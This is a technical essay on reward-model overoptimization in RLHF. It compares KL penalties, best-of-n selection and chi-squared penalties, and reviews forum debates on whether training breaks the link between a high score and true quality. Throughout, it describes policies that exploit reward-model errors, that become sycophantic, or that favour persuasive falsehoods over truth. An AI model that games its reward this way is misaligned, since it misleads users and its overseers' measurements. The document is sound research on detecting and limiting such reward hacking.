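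The same thing can happen when training has several stages and each uses the previous stage's model as its reference. Developers can avoid the problem by also measuring KL from the original model. Ackermann and colleagues did this in their reset experiments, although even the total distance was not enough to predict quality there.

### What other measurements miss

The most obvious alternative to KL is the proxy reward. RL and best-of-n look more alike when compared by proxy reward than by KL, but the proxy reward keeps rising during overoptimization, and its scale can vary between reward models. It is also hard to forecast, since Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted its growth well. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the proxy reward and KL can both look normal while quality falls, and that developers often skip a separate evaluation or run one only at the end.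 KL is more dependable for spotting a broken training run. Lambert writes that researchers follow it closely partly because a very large value can indicate a bug.

Developers can also check how well the reward model predicts preferences on comparisons it was not trained on. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on such comparisons withstand optimization equally well, regardless of size or amount of training data. This could help a team choose a reward model before training the policy. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model's accuracy can differ between the answers in its training data and those of the optimized policy. Accuracy on comparisons like those in the training data could therefore stay high while the policy exploits errors in how the reward model scores other answers. The book also recommends checking the reward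 model's calibration and reading the answers with extreme scores.

For direct alignment methods, neither accuracy on preference pairs nor training loss predicted win rates well for models of a given size. A problem can show up in KL but not in the loss. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and another in which B beats A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, regardless of C's probability. A policy that gives C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each therefore has the same loss as the reference model, but its KL from that model is 3.7 nats.

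Another option is to train a second reward model and use it only for evaluation. Lambert describes an experiment that split the preference data in half, using one half to train the reward model for RL and the other to train a test model. The test model can reveal errors specific to the first model. It is less likely to reveal errors that both models learned from the same kind of data, such as a bias toward long answers.

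Some gauges compare the proxy directly with the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between the two over a moving window of training. It also tracks a "regret gap", the gain in proxy reward minus a multiple of the gain in true reward. The multiple is the number of points the proxy gains per point of true reward in the first 10% of training, when the two are assumed to rise together. If the multiple is 2, later gains of 5 points in proxy reward and 1.5 in true reward give a gap of 2, even though the true reward is still rising. The gap can therefore appear before overoptimization does, but exploitation of the proxy during the first 10% would distort the multiple.

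Average rewards can also hide errors in the highest-scoring answers, which influence training the most. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore compares the full distributions of proxy and gold scores on 2,000 new instructions every 300 training steps. Like the correlation and the regret gap, this comparison requires a gold reward, which developers seldom have outside a synthetic experiment.

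Researchers can use signals from inside the model without a gold reward once they have established what those signals mean. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a policy's internal representations of answers that exploited the reward model differed clearly from those of normal answers. The illustration used only eight answers of each kind. Its reward model had learned to favour apologies, so the difference might partly reflect a recognizable style, and a new exploit might produce different representations.

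Ackermann and colleagues found that the training gradient grew when a policy began to exploit errors in its judge. However, the gradient also spiked at the start of each round in their reset experiments, which did not necessarily indicate a problem. It could also stay small where the proxy is flat but wrong, the same risk they noted for gradient regularization.

People's judgments of the policy's latest answers come closest to measuring quality, but they are expensive and noisy. Detecting a fall in win rate from 60% to 57% with reasonable confidence takes more than 2,000 judgments for each version of the policy. A language model can judge far more answers, but it may miss the same flaws as the reward model, as with the invented refusals that a gold judge scored highly. KL takes very little compute, so a team can at least use it to decide when to run the next human evaluation.

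## Why equal KL can mean unequal exposure to reward-model errors

KL divergence averages the log of the density ratio, which is an output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference model. This average can stay small even when one output has become much more likely. Suppose the reference model gives one answer once in a million samples, and a new policy gives it 1% of the time without changing the relative probabilities of the other answers. The density ratio for that answer is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only 0.01 × log 10,000 + 0.99 × log 0.99, or about 0.08 nats.

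Best-of-4 has a KL of 0.64 nats, nearly eight times as much, but it cannot make any answer more than four times as likely.

### The limit on density ratios under best-of-n

Best-of-n can return an answer y only if at least one of the n draws produced it. Each draw produces y with probability π₀(y), so by the union bound, best-of-n returns y with probability at most n·π₀(y). The density ratio is therefore at most n.

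The proof doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy, so the limit holds however wrong the scores are. It also holds for groups of answers. If one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers contains dangerous medical advice, best-of-16 gives such advice at most 16 times in 10,000, even if the reward model gives it the highest scores. For the same reason, the average of any measure of harm that is never negative can grow at most n-fold.

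This protection weakens as n grows, and it covers a single round of selection from the reference model. With repeated rounds, the limits multiply. If the one-in-a-million answer had the top score, best-of-n would need about 10,050 samples to return it 1% of the time. Best-of-n's KL would then be 8.2 nats, a hundred times the KL of the policy that changed only that answer's probability.

### From density ratios to average error

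Density ratios matter because a reward model's accuracy on the reference model's answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on answers that the reference model rarely gives. Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on answer y. Its average under a new policy π equals an average under the reference model in which each answer counts in proportion to its density ratio:

average of e under π = average under π₀ of [π(y)/π₀(y)] · e(y).

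The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Applying it to the right-hand side gives

average of e under π ≤ √(C · mean squared error under π₀),

where C is the average under π₀ of the squared density ratio. This equals the average density ratio under π itself, because multiplying by one factor of π/π₀ turns an average under π₀ into an average under π. C is called the coverage coefficient. It is 1 when the policy equals the reference model, and it exceeds 1 by the chi-squared divergence, another standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

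For best-of-n with continuous scores, the density at rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average of its square over all ranks is C = n²/(2n−1), slightly more than n/2. When scores are normally distributed, the penalized optimum shifts their distribution up by μ standard deviations. The KL is then μ²/2, and C = exp(μ²) = exp(2·KL).

A policy's coefficient is always at least exp(KL), because the log of an average is never less than the average of the log. The table includes this minimum.

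| Policy | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio | Coverage coefficient | Minimum at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-million answer raised to 1% | 0.08 | 10,000 | 101 | 1.1 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Penalized optimum, normal scores | 0.64 | no limit | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 64 | 32 | 24 |
| Penalized optimum, normal scores | 3.17 | no limit | 572 | 24 |

Best-of-n's coefficient stays fairly close to the minimum, while the penalized optimum's is the square of the minimum. The difference comes from answers that score far above average. At a KL of 3.17 nats, the penalized optimum makes an answer that scores five standard deviations above average more than 12,000 times as likely as under the reference model, while best-of-64 makes it at most 64 times as likely.

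The limit on average error is the square root of C times the mean squared error, so it is about four times as large for the penalized optimum as for best-of-64. Suppose the root mean squared error under the reference model is 0.1 standard deviations of the score. Best-of-64 raises the proxy reward by 2.3, and its average error is then at most 0.57. The penalized optimum raises the proxy reward by 2.5, but its average error can be as high as 2.4, so nearly all of that gain could be error. Even if the penalized optimum only matched best-of-64's gain, its C would be about 240.

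These figures compare bounds, not observed harm. The average error reaches the bound only if errors are proportional to density ratios, which means they grow exponentially with the score for the penalized optimum. If the reward model's errors were the same size on every answer, both methods would have the same average error. The coefficient shows the most harm a reward model with a given accuracy could cause, and real reward models may cause far less.

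### One badly overrated sentence

A single large error shows the contrast more concretely. In a comment on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), an AI Alignment Forum post, LawrenceC gives an example with a million ordinary sentences, whose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Assume the reference model produces every sentence equally often.

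LawrenceC considers thresholding, or sampling until the reward is above 99. About 10,000 ordinary sentences pass, so thresholding returns the erroneous one about once in 10,000 times. Best-of-100 has almost the same risk, because it returns the erroneous sentence whenever one of its 100 draws produces it. The penalized optimum gives the erroneous sentence a weight of exp(100,000/β), so the outcome depends very sharply on β.

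| Method | Chance of the erroneous sentence | Average score of ordinary sentences returned | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0001% | 50 | 0 |
| Threshold of 99 | 0.01% | 99.5 | 4.6 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.01% | 99.0 | 3.6 |
| Penalized optimum, β = 20,000 | 0.015% | 50.04 | 0.0006 |
| Penalized optimum, β = 10,000 | 2.1% | 50.08 | 0.19 |
| Penalized optimum, β = 7,000 | 61% | 50.12 | 7.8 |
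| Penalized optimum, β = 5,000 | 99.8% | 50.17 | 13.8 |

No value of β gives a useful result. A penalty large enough to keep the erroneous sentence rare barely changes the probabilities of the ordinary sentences. Raising the ordinary sentences' average score to 90 would take a β of about 10, and the policy would then practically always return the erroneous sentence. LawrenceC likewise thought it very tricky, if not impossible, to set the KL penalty correctly here.

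The difference comes from the size of the erroneous sentence's score. If developers cap rewards at 100, that sentence scores no higher than the best ordinary one. The penalized optimum with β = 1 then returns the erroneous sentence about once in 10,000 times, and the ordinary sentences average 99, as with best-of-100. Capping works in this example because developers know that a score above 100 must be wrong. LawrenceC makes the same exception for errors that clipping removes.

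Best-of-n also becomes unsafe when n is large enough, and it is safe in practice partly because drawing that many samples takes too much compute. With a million samples, it would return the erroneous sentence 63% of the time. LawrenceC notes that RL can easily find text 30 nats from the base model, which best-of-n could match only with about 10 trillion samples, and doubts that best-of-n would be safe at that number.

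A real training run could also miss the error. If the sentence's probability stayed at one in a million, a run that sampled 100,000 answers would have about a 10% chance of producing it. The table describes exact optima, and an imperfect optimizer may never sample the answers that make those optima bad.

Buck argued that neither method is predictably worse at a given level of reward unless we assume something about how the scores relate to true quality. In the example, that assumption is a rare and enormous upward error. If the errors were small and spread evenly over the answers, the choice of method would matter much less.

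An older theoretical argument for thresholding is a 2015 theorem by Taylor, cited by LawrenceC, about quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of a reference distribution. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% achieves the highest expected reward of any policy guaranteed not to multiply any expected cost by more than 100. Best-of-n approximates a quantilizer. LawrenceC adds that RL with a KL penalty is also optimal in the worst case, but over a narrower set of true rewards, those close enough to the proxy. A true reward that gives the erroneous sentence a low score is very far from the proxy on that sentence.

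### When reward errors have heavy tails

A limit on KL can also limit the average error, but it needs stronger assumptions than the coverage bound. For every positive t,

average error under π ≤ [KL + log(average of exp(t·error) under π₀)] / t.

This inequality is useful only if the average of exp(t·error) is finite for some t. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential, this average is infinite for every t and the inequality gives no limit.

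In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso prove that when reward-model error is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL at the same time. They choose a large threshold T and raise the probability of an error above T to c/T, keeping the relative odds on each side of the threshold unchanged. Errors above T then contribute at least T × c/T = c to the average error, while the KL is roughly (c/T) · log[(c/T)/p], where p is the original probability of exceeding T. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of T, so for any fixed c the KL shrinks towards zero as T rises.

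The table uses c = 10. The probability that an error exceeds T is 1/T³ in the heavy-tailed case and exp(−T) in the exponential case.

| Threshold T | Share of answers with an error above T | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

All of these policies gain about 10 points or more of proxy reward from error alone. When the error has a heavy tail, the required KL falls almost to zero. The penalized objective then has no maximum, however large β is, because a policy can keep raising its reward while its penalty approaches zero. The formula for the penalized optimum also fails because its normalizing constant Z is infinite.

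Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the gold reward's own tail is light, the gold reward cannot rise when KL goes to zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the gold reward ends up no higher than the reference model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof applies to language models because each token is added to the existing text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

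Such a policy would be hard to recognize from a sample of its answers, because only one answer in 100,000 has a huge error in the last row of the table. The scores might reveal it, since an answer that earns a million points should stand out in a training log.

The result shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow during training, in which case the gold reward might rise too. They are more worried about systems that keep KL at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, such a system can raise it further without increasing KL by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting ordinary answers get worse.

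#### Light tails and independence

The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the gold reward. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus the error, so the factor exp(r/β) splits into one factor for the gold reward and another for the error. If the gold reward and the error are independent, the penalized optimum reweights the gold reward exactly as it would without the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average gold reward then grows without limit as β falls towards zero, provided the gold reward has no upper limit.

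This holds at every β only if the tails are lighter than exponential. In the exponential column above, 10 points of error take about 10 nats of KL, so when β is below 1, the penalty is smaller than the reward gained from the error.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If errors were independent and light-tailed, overoptimization should not happen, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and true quality depend on each other, perhaps because answers with large errors also have features that people dislike. They give a counterexample showing that it is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. The gold reward is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except on answers with a gold reward between −1 and 1, where it has normally distributed noise. When the noise varies more than the gold reward does, nearly all of the highest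 scores belong to answers in that range, so stricter selection cannot push the average gold reward above about 1.

#### Tests of two reward models

To find out whether heavy tails occur in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were approximately normal, and so light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed, but random tokens are a much less realistic reference distribution than Llama's texts.

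Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This is the opposite of the catastrophic pattern, in which a policy gains a lot of reward with very little KL.

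The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out an exploit that scores much higher. Light-tailed scores also do not prove that errors are light-tailed, because a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed gold reward could cancel, although that would be unusual. Future systems may use rewards that are heavy-tailed, such as the profits of a stock-trading agent. Capping such a reward would remove the mathematical problem but also teach the agent to ignore very large gains and losses.

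#### Selection under heavy tails

Selecting for a high score has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average gold reward of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises, if error and gold reward are independent and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the gold reward's. The proof requires a slightly stronger form of heavy tail than the KL result does.

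For example, suppose the gold reward is standard normal and the error exceeds any x above 1 with probability 1/x³. Answers with a total score above 3, about one in 10, have an average gold reward of 1.3. That average falls to 0.31 for answers scoring above 10, about one in 940, and to 0.03 for those scoring above 100, about one in a million. Answers with moderately high scores are therefore often good, but extreme scores are almost always due to error.

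Best-of-n should follow a similar path as n grows, but for any fixed n its average error is at most n times the average under the reference model. Choosing a small n therefore limits the average error even if nobody knows how heavy the tail is. Choosing β gives no similar guarantee in this example, because the penalized objective has no maximum at any β.

### How much best-of-n can guarantee

The limit on density ratios makes best-of-n fairly robust at small n, but the best n also depends on how often the reference model gives good answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out this tradeoff for rewards between 0 and a fixed maximum. It measures a method by its regret, which is how far the method's average gold reward falls below that of a chosen comparison policy.

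Some regret is unavoidable. Let ε be the reward model's root mean squared error on the reference model's answers, and let C now be the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. Huang and colleagues prove that every method has regret of at least a quarter of √C · ε in some cases. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.025. More computation cannot remove this regret, because the regret comes from missing information about the gold reward.

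For best-of-n, they prove an upper bound with two parts. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, it is

regret ≤ C/n + √n · ε.

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparison policy's. The second term accounts for errors in the reward model. It has the same form as the Cauchy–Schwarz bound above, since best-of-n's own coverage coefficient is at most n. If C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this simplified bound is 0.67 for n = 16, about 0.19 for n = 160 and 1.0 for n = 10,000.

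Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n's regret grows roughly as √n · ε, because a rising upper bound alone does not prove that performance falls. In these cases, the reward model is wrong about answers so rare that they appear only when n is large.

They also prove that best-of-n cannot always achieve the lowest possible regret, even with the best n. Its regret can be on the order of ε^(2/3), while the unavoidable regret is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The gap arises because finding good answers requires a large n, but guarding against reward errors requires a small one.

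The disadvantage nearly disappears when the comparison policy's largest density ratio is not much greater than its average one. For example, suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the comparison policy is the reference model restricted to right answers. This policy raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n then matches the lower bound up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

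### Replacing KL with a chi-squared penalty

If the coverage coefficient is what limits error, developers could penalize it directly. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a multiple of the chi-squared divergence, which they define as (C−1)/2, with C now the coefficient of the optimized policy. The policy that maximizes average proxy reward minus β times this divergence is

π(y) = π₀(y) · max{0, (r(y) − λ)/β},

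where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The density ratio rises in a straight line with reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, a chi-squared penalty keeps density ratios to about 20, while a KL penalty allows 485 million.

The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm approximates this policy without retraining the model. It draws n answers, scores them, and gives an answer with score r the weight max{0, (r − λ)/β}, choosing λ so that the weights average one. It then goes through a set of answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 10, and β is 3. Then λ is 1 and the weights are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 3, so sampling in proportion to them picks the top answer 75% of the time and never picks the lowest.

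In the algorithm, n controls only computation, and β controls caution. With the right β, the algorithm's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, and for any fixed β the guarantee holds as n grows. However, the ideal β depends on C and ε, which developers seldom know. Performance that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall as n grows, but not below that level.

A chi-squared penalty is still sensitive to the size of an error. In the erroneous-sentence example, a chi-squared penalty with β = 10 brings the ordinary sentences to an average of 85 and returns the erroneous one 1% of the time, whereas a KL penalty with the same β would return it almost every time. Best-of-100 does better than either penalty because how far the erroneous score is above the rest doesn't affect which sentence it selects.

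#### Results on mathematics problems

Huang and colleagues tested both forms of selection on GSM8K with Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the reference model. They generated about 20,000 answers per problem and resampled from them. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the reference model for four proxy reward models.

| Proxy reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
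| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n at first did better than the reference model but eventually did worse, while the new algorithm avoided this decline. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n did about as well as the new algorithm or slightly better, even with a very large n, so a larger sample did little harm when the reward model was good.

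The comparison favors the new algorithm, because the table reports it at its best β but best-of-n at a fixed n. A smaller n would have helped best-of-n with the weakest reward model. On MATH and on parts of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the new algorithm usually had the higher average, but the margins of error overlapped for every reward model. Huang and colleagues suspect they overlapped because answers on these tasks are graded only as right or wrong, and under their theory best-of-n should be close to optimal in that setting. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades, such as judging whole proofs, but have not tested this.

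#### Chi-squared penalties in training

Developers can also use a chi-squared penalty in training. Some of the same researchers did so in 2024 with χPO, which trains a policy on a fixed set of preference data. According to Huang and colleagues, that work proved that the chi-squared penalty can also reach the best possible regret in this setting, and that in some cases the optimum under a KL penalty does not reach it for any β.

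This objection to the KL penalty is stronger than the one from the experiments on reward per nat. The penalized optimum earns the most proxy reward at a given KL, but it may be a poor choice when the reward model has errors. However, the objection applies to the worst case, and a model trained with a chi-squared penalty could fall short of its exact optimum for the same reasons as one trained with a KL penalty.

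Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that penalizing the difference between two policies' actions can be ineffective. A slight change in steering, for example, can send a car to a completely different place. They propose penalizing the difference in how often the policies reach each state instead. Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty has the same weakness under heavy tails whether it compares states or actions, so comparing states solves a different problem from limiting density ratios.

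### Softening the selection

Soft best-of-n also limits exposure to errors without training. It picks one of n answers with weights exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is a temperature. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how this method behaves when the reward model is wrong. The analysis first replaces each score with its rank among the reference model's answers, so every reward lies between 0 and 1 and only errors in the ordering matter.

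Softening lowers the limit on density ratios. The chance of picking a particular draw is highest when its reward is 1 and the others' rewards are 0, which gives

density ratio ≤ n / [1 + (n−1) · exp(−1/λ)].

With 64 samples and λ = 0.5, the density ratio is at most 6.7, compared with 64 for plain best-of-n. The ratio never exceeds exp(1/λ), or 7.4 here, however large n becomes. The log of the bound for a given n is Aminian and colleagues' upper bound on KL.

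With many samples, their regret bound for plain best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest error on any answer. For soft best-of-n, the bound replaces the largest error with an average that gives large errors extra weight, and that average falls towards the ordinary mean squared error as λ rises. But the bound also gains a term proportional to λ, because softer selection more often passes over the best answer. When the largest error is much greater than the typical one, some intermediate λ can give a smaller regret bound than plain best-of-n. With a perfect reward model, plain best-of-n has the smaller bound.

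Unlike Huang and colleagues' bound, this one does not grow with n. The two are compatible because Huang and colleagues' bound uses the reward model's average error, which can be small even when the model is badly wrong about a rare answer. This bound uses the largest error, which already includes errors on rare answers.

The new bound is often too loose to be informative. It multiplies the error by the sum of √(1/p), where p is the reference model's probability of giving a top-scoring answer, and a similar factor for the truly best answers. If both probabilities are one in 10,000, the multiplier is 200. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative for plain best-of-n unless the largest error is below 0.005. For long answers, the probability of any particular best answer is usually far lower than one in 10,000. Aminian and colleagues also derive lower bounds on regret, but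 these subtract an error term that can make them negative and therefore uninformative. The theory therefore gives conditions under which softening may help but doesn't prove that it does.

The experiment by Aminian and colleagues gives some direct support. They used a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model to answer prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, drew up to 256 samples per prompt, and had a language model judge harmlessness. With a weak proxy reward model, plain best-of-n got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. The differences were small, and all scores stayed close to those of the unselected answers. A stronger reward model raised harmlessness much more than any choice of λ did with the weak one.

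## Whether selection preserves good qualities that training can destroy

Limits on density ratios protect against rare, very large errors in the reward. Another argument for selection concerns ordinary answers, and qualities such as truthfulness that the reward model doesn't measure directly but that tend to accompany a high score. In his December 2022 post, Buck wrote that RLHF did not seem worse to him than prompting a model carefully or filtering its outputs. (Filtering covers best-of-n and any other way of sampling answers and keeping those that score well.) A commenter, davidad, replied with an argument in four steps:

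1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. For example, people approve of an impressive but invented explanation more readily than of "I don't know".
2. A model that learns to predict text picks up some of the correlations in that text between signs of quality, such as sounding well reasoned, and quality itself, such as agreeing with known facts.
3. RL pushes the model to break these correlations in favour of the signs.
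4. Filtering finished answers keeps the correlations, so the answers that pass are more likely to have the quality people wanted.

Buck accepted the first two steps and was unsure about the other two.

### Raising a score without raising quality

Erik Jenner gave a simple example of how step 3 could happen, using two positively correlated, normally distributed quantities, X and Y. We can think of X as the score and Y as true quality. Suppose both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. An answer's expected quality is then half its score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 draws has an average score of 3.24, so its average quality is 1.62.

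Training could instead change the distribution until single draws average 3.24 on X. If it moves only the mean of X, the average of Y stays at zero, and the expected quality of an answer that scores 3.24 falls from 1.62 to 0.

Jenner suggests that a language model may have partly separate mechanisms for producing truth and for producing high ratings. Changing the weights could strengthen the mechanism for high ratings without strengthening the one for truth, and he sees no way for selection to do the same. He is unsure what changes RLHF makes, so his example shows only that training can lose quality that selection would have kept at the same score.

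### Why the exact optimum keeps the correlation

Buck replied that RL with a KL penalty should end with the reference distribution reweighted towards answers the overseer likes, and that this doesn't generally cause more trouble of this kind than best-of-n.

His reply is correct for the exact optimum. Because both methods reweight answers by score alone, answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities, and the expected quality at each score stays the same. In Jenner's example, the expected quality is half the score under either method.

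The KL penalty also discourages the change that Jenner describes. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, and training moves their means to x and y without changing their spread or correlation, the KL divergence is (x² − xy + y²)/1.5.

| Way of reaching an average score of 3.24 | Average quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 1.62 | 5.91 |
| Penalized optimum, β ≈ 0.31 | 1.62 | 5.25 |
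| Moving only the mean of X | 0 | 7.00 |
| Moving both means by 3.24 | 3.24 | 7.00 |

Moving only the mean of X takes 1.75 nats more KL than the penalized optimum, which adds 0.54 points to the penalty when β is 0.31. But raising quality as much as the score takes that same amount of KL. Extra KL at a given score can therefore indicate that the relationship between score and quality has changed, but not whether the change is for better or worse.

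Davidad had assumed that the penalty in RLHF was only PPO's limit on each update, and he felt slightly better about RLHF after learning otherwise. He still objected that everything depends on the penalty's weight, because a very light penalty doesn't protect the correlations and a very heavy one keeps the model from responding to feedback at all. In the example, a weight of 0.001 would subtract less than 0.002 points for the extra 1.75 nats, a difference that the noise in a training run could easily hide. LawrenceC answered that developers could raise the weight, and that filtering involves the same tradeoff because someone has to choose the minimum score.

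Buck was not fully satisfied with his own reply either, because he wanted an argument that didn't rely on the KL penalty.

### When equal scores hide different behaviour

Even the exact methods can differ in quality at the same average score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much each method changes the average of any behaviour g that the reward does not measure directly:

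change under the penalized optimum = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

change under best-of-n = n · Cov(g, uⁿ⁻¹)

Here r is the score, u is the answer's rank, and both covariances are over the reference model's answers. Both methods make a bad behaviour more common if it is overrepresented among high-scoring answers. But they weight high scores differently, so when a behaviour's frequency changes unevenly with the score, one method can make it more common while the other makes it less common.

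Adding numbers to one of Shapira and colleagues' theoretical cases shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose half of the reference model's answers agree with a user's false belief and always score 1. The other half correct the user, and 99% of these corrections score 0, while 1% are so well argued that they score 10.

| Method | Average score | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
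| Reference model | 0.55 | 50% |
| Best-of-4 | 1.12 | 92% |
| Penalized optimum, β ≈ 3.8 | 1.12 | 54% |

Best-of-4 usually draws at least one agreeing answer and rarely draws an excellent correction. The penalized optimum reaches the same average score mostly by making excellent corrections more common. If the agreeing answers had the rare high scores instead, best-of-4 would agree less often than the penalized optimum. So preserving the relationship between score and quality doesn't guarantee that selection preserves more quality at a given average score.

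### Capabilities that compete for control

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a model in which RL does much worse than filtering. Marks supposes that a language model has three submodules. A tries to be both true and persuasive, B tries only to be true, and C tries only to be persuasive. The model gives them weights a, b and c, which add up to 1, and its answers have

truth T = a·A + b·B

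persuasiveness P = a·A + c·C,

where A, B and C are independent, normally distributed draws. The reward measures only persuasiveness.

T and P are correlated because they share the term a·A. By ordinary linear regression, the average truth of answers with persuasiveness p is

mean of T + [Cov(T, P) / Var(P)] · (p − mean of P).

The covariance is a²·Var(A), and the variance of P is a²·Var(A) + c²·Var(C). The slope is therefore positive whenever a is positive, so filtering for persuasiveness also raises truth.

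For example, let the weights be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, every variance be 1, and the means of A, B and C be 1, 1 and 2. Truth averages 0.7, persuasiveness averages 1.0, and the slope is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Best-of-27 raises average persuasiveness to 2.0 and average truth to 1.34.

Marks assumes that RL changes only the weights given to the submodules, not the submodules themselves. Average persuasiveness is a times the mean of A plus c times the mean of C, so RL maximizes it by giving all the weight to whichever submodule has the larger mean. The table compares the example above with one in which A averages 2 and C averages 1.

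| More persuasive submodule | Method | Persuasiveness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (persuasive only) | Best-of-27 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| C (persuasive only) | RL | 2.0 | 0 |
| A (true and persuasive) | Best-of-17 | 2.0 | 1.67 |
| A (true and persuasive) | RL | 2.0 | 2.0 |

RL loses all truthfulness when the purely persuasive submodule is the more persuasive one, but does better than selection when the truthful submodule is.

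Paul Christiano objected that the loss comes from a limit on the model's abilities. Because the weights must add up to 1, the model cannot give A and C full weight at once. He argued that with a KL penalty, only a limit of this kind could make RL differ from filtering in this way. Without a penalty, he thought the outcome would depend on the details of gradient descent, and he wasn't sure which method would do better.

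The first row of results supports Christiano's point about the exact optimum. If the penalized optimum could be any distribution, it would reach a persuasiveness of 2.0 and a truth of 1.34, the same truth as best-of-27, at a KL of 2 nats.

Removing the limit on the weights, however, does not remove the whole difference. If each weight could rise to 1 independently, RL would raise a and c to 1 and leave b at 0.3. Persuasiveness would then average 3.0 and truth 1.3. Selection from the original model would reach a truth of 1.98 at that level of persuasiveness, although it would take almost 20,000 draws. Marks similarly replied that, whatever the weights, his model can only combine its three submodules, so it cannot reproduce the distribution that filtering gives.

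A heavy enough KL penalty would still help this limited model. In the first example, weights of 0, 0.05 and 0.95 give a persuasiveness of 1.9 and a truth of 0.05, at a KL of about 10 nats. A penalty weight of 0.01 deducts only 0.1 points for that KL, so the change is still well worth making. If the penalty weight is 0.1, the deduction rises to about 1 point, and the result is worse than not training at all.

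Marks had little confidence in his example, partly because it treats a language model as a fixed collection of capabilities, which conflicts with the common view that neural networks can approximate almost any function. He worried most about how he had modeled the competition between capabilities, and Christiano shared that worry because the assumption leads almost directly to the conclusion. Marks also pointed out that best-of-n overoptimizes in real experiments but never does in his model, where truth keeps rising with persuasiveness. He therefore doubted that the example explains the overoptimization observed in RLHF.

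### How much selection the correlations survive

Jenner had first raised a different objection to davidad's argument, which was that strong enough filtering can also break correlations. Steps 3 and 4 may therefore not both hold when filtering and fine-tuning reach the same score. Jenner wondered whether filtering seems safer only because people rarely filter hard enough to match a fine-tuned model.

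His own example shows this if we change it so that one answer in 1,000 is a polished falsehood with a quality of −2 that scores above every ordinary answer. Best-of-100 still has an average quality of 0.94, but best-of-1,000 returns a falsehood 63% of the time, and its average quality falls to −0.67. LawrenceC made the same point when he expressed doubts about drawing trillions of samples.

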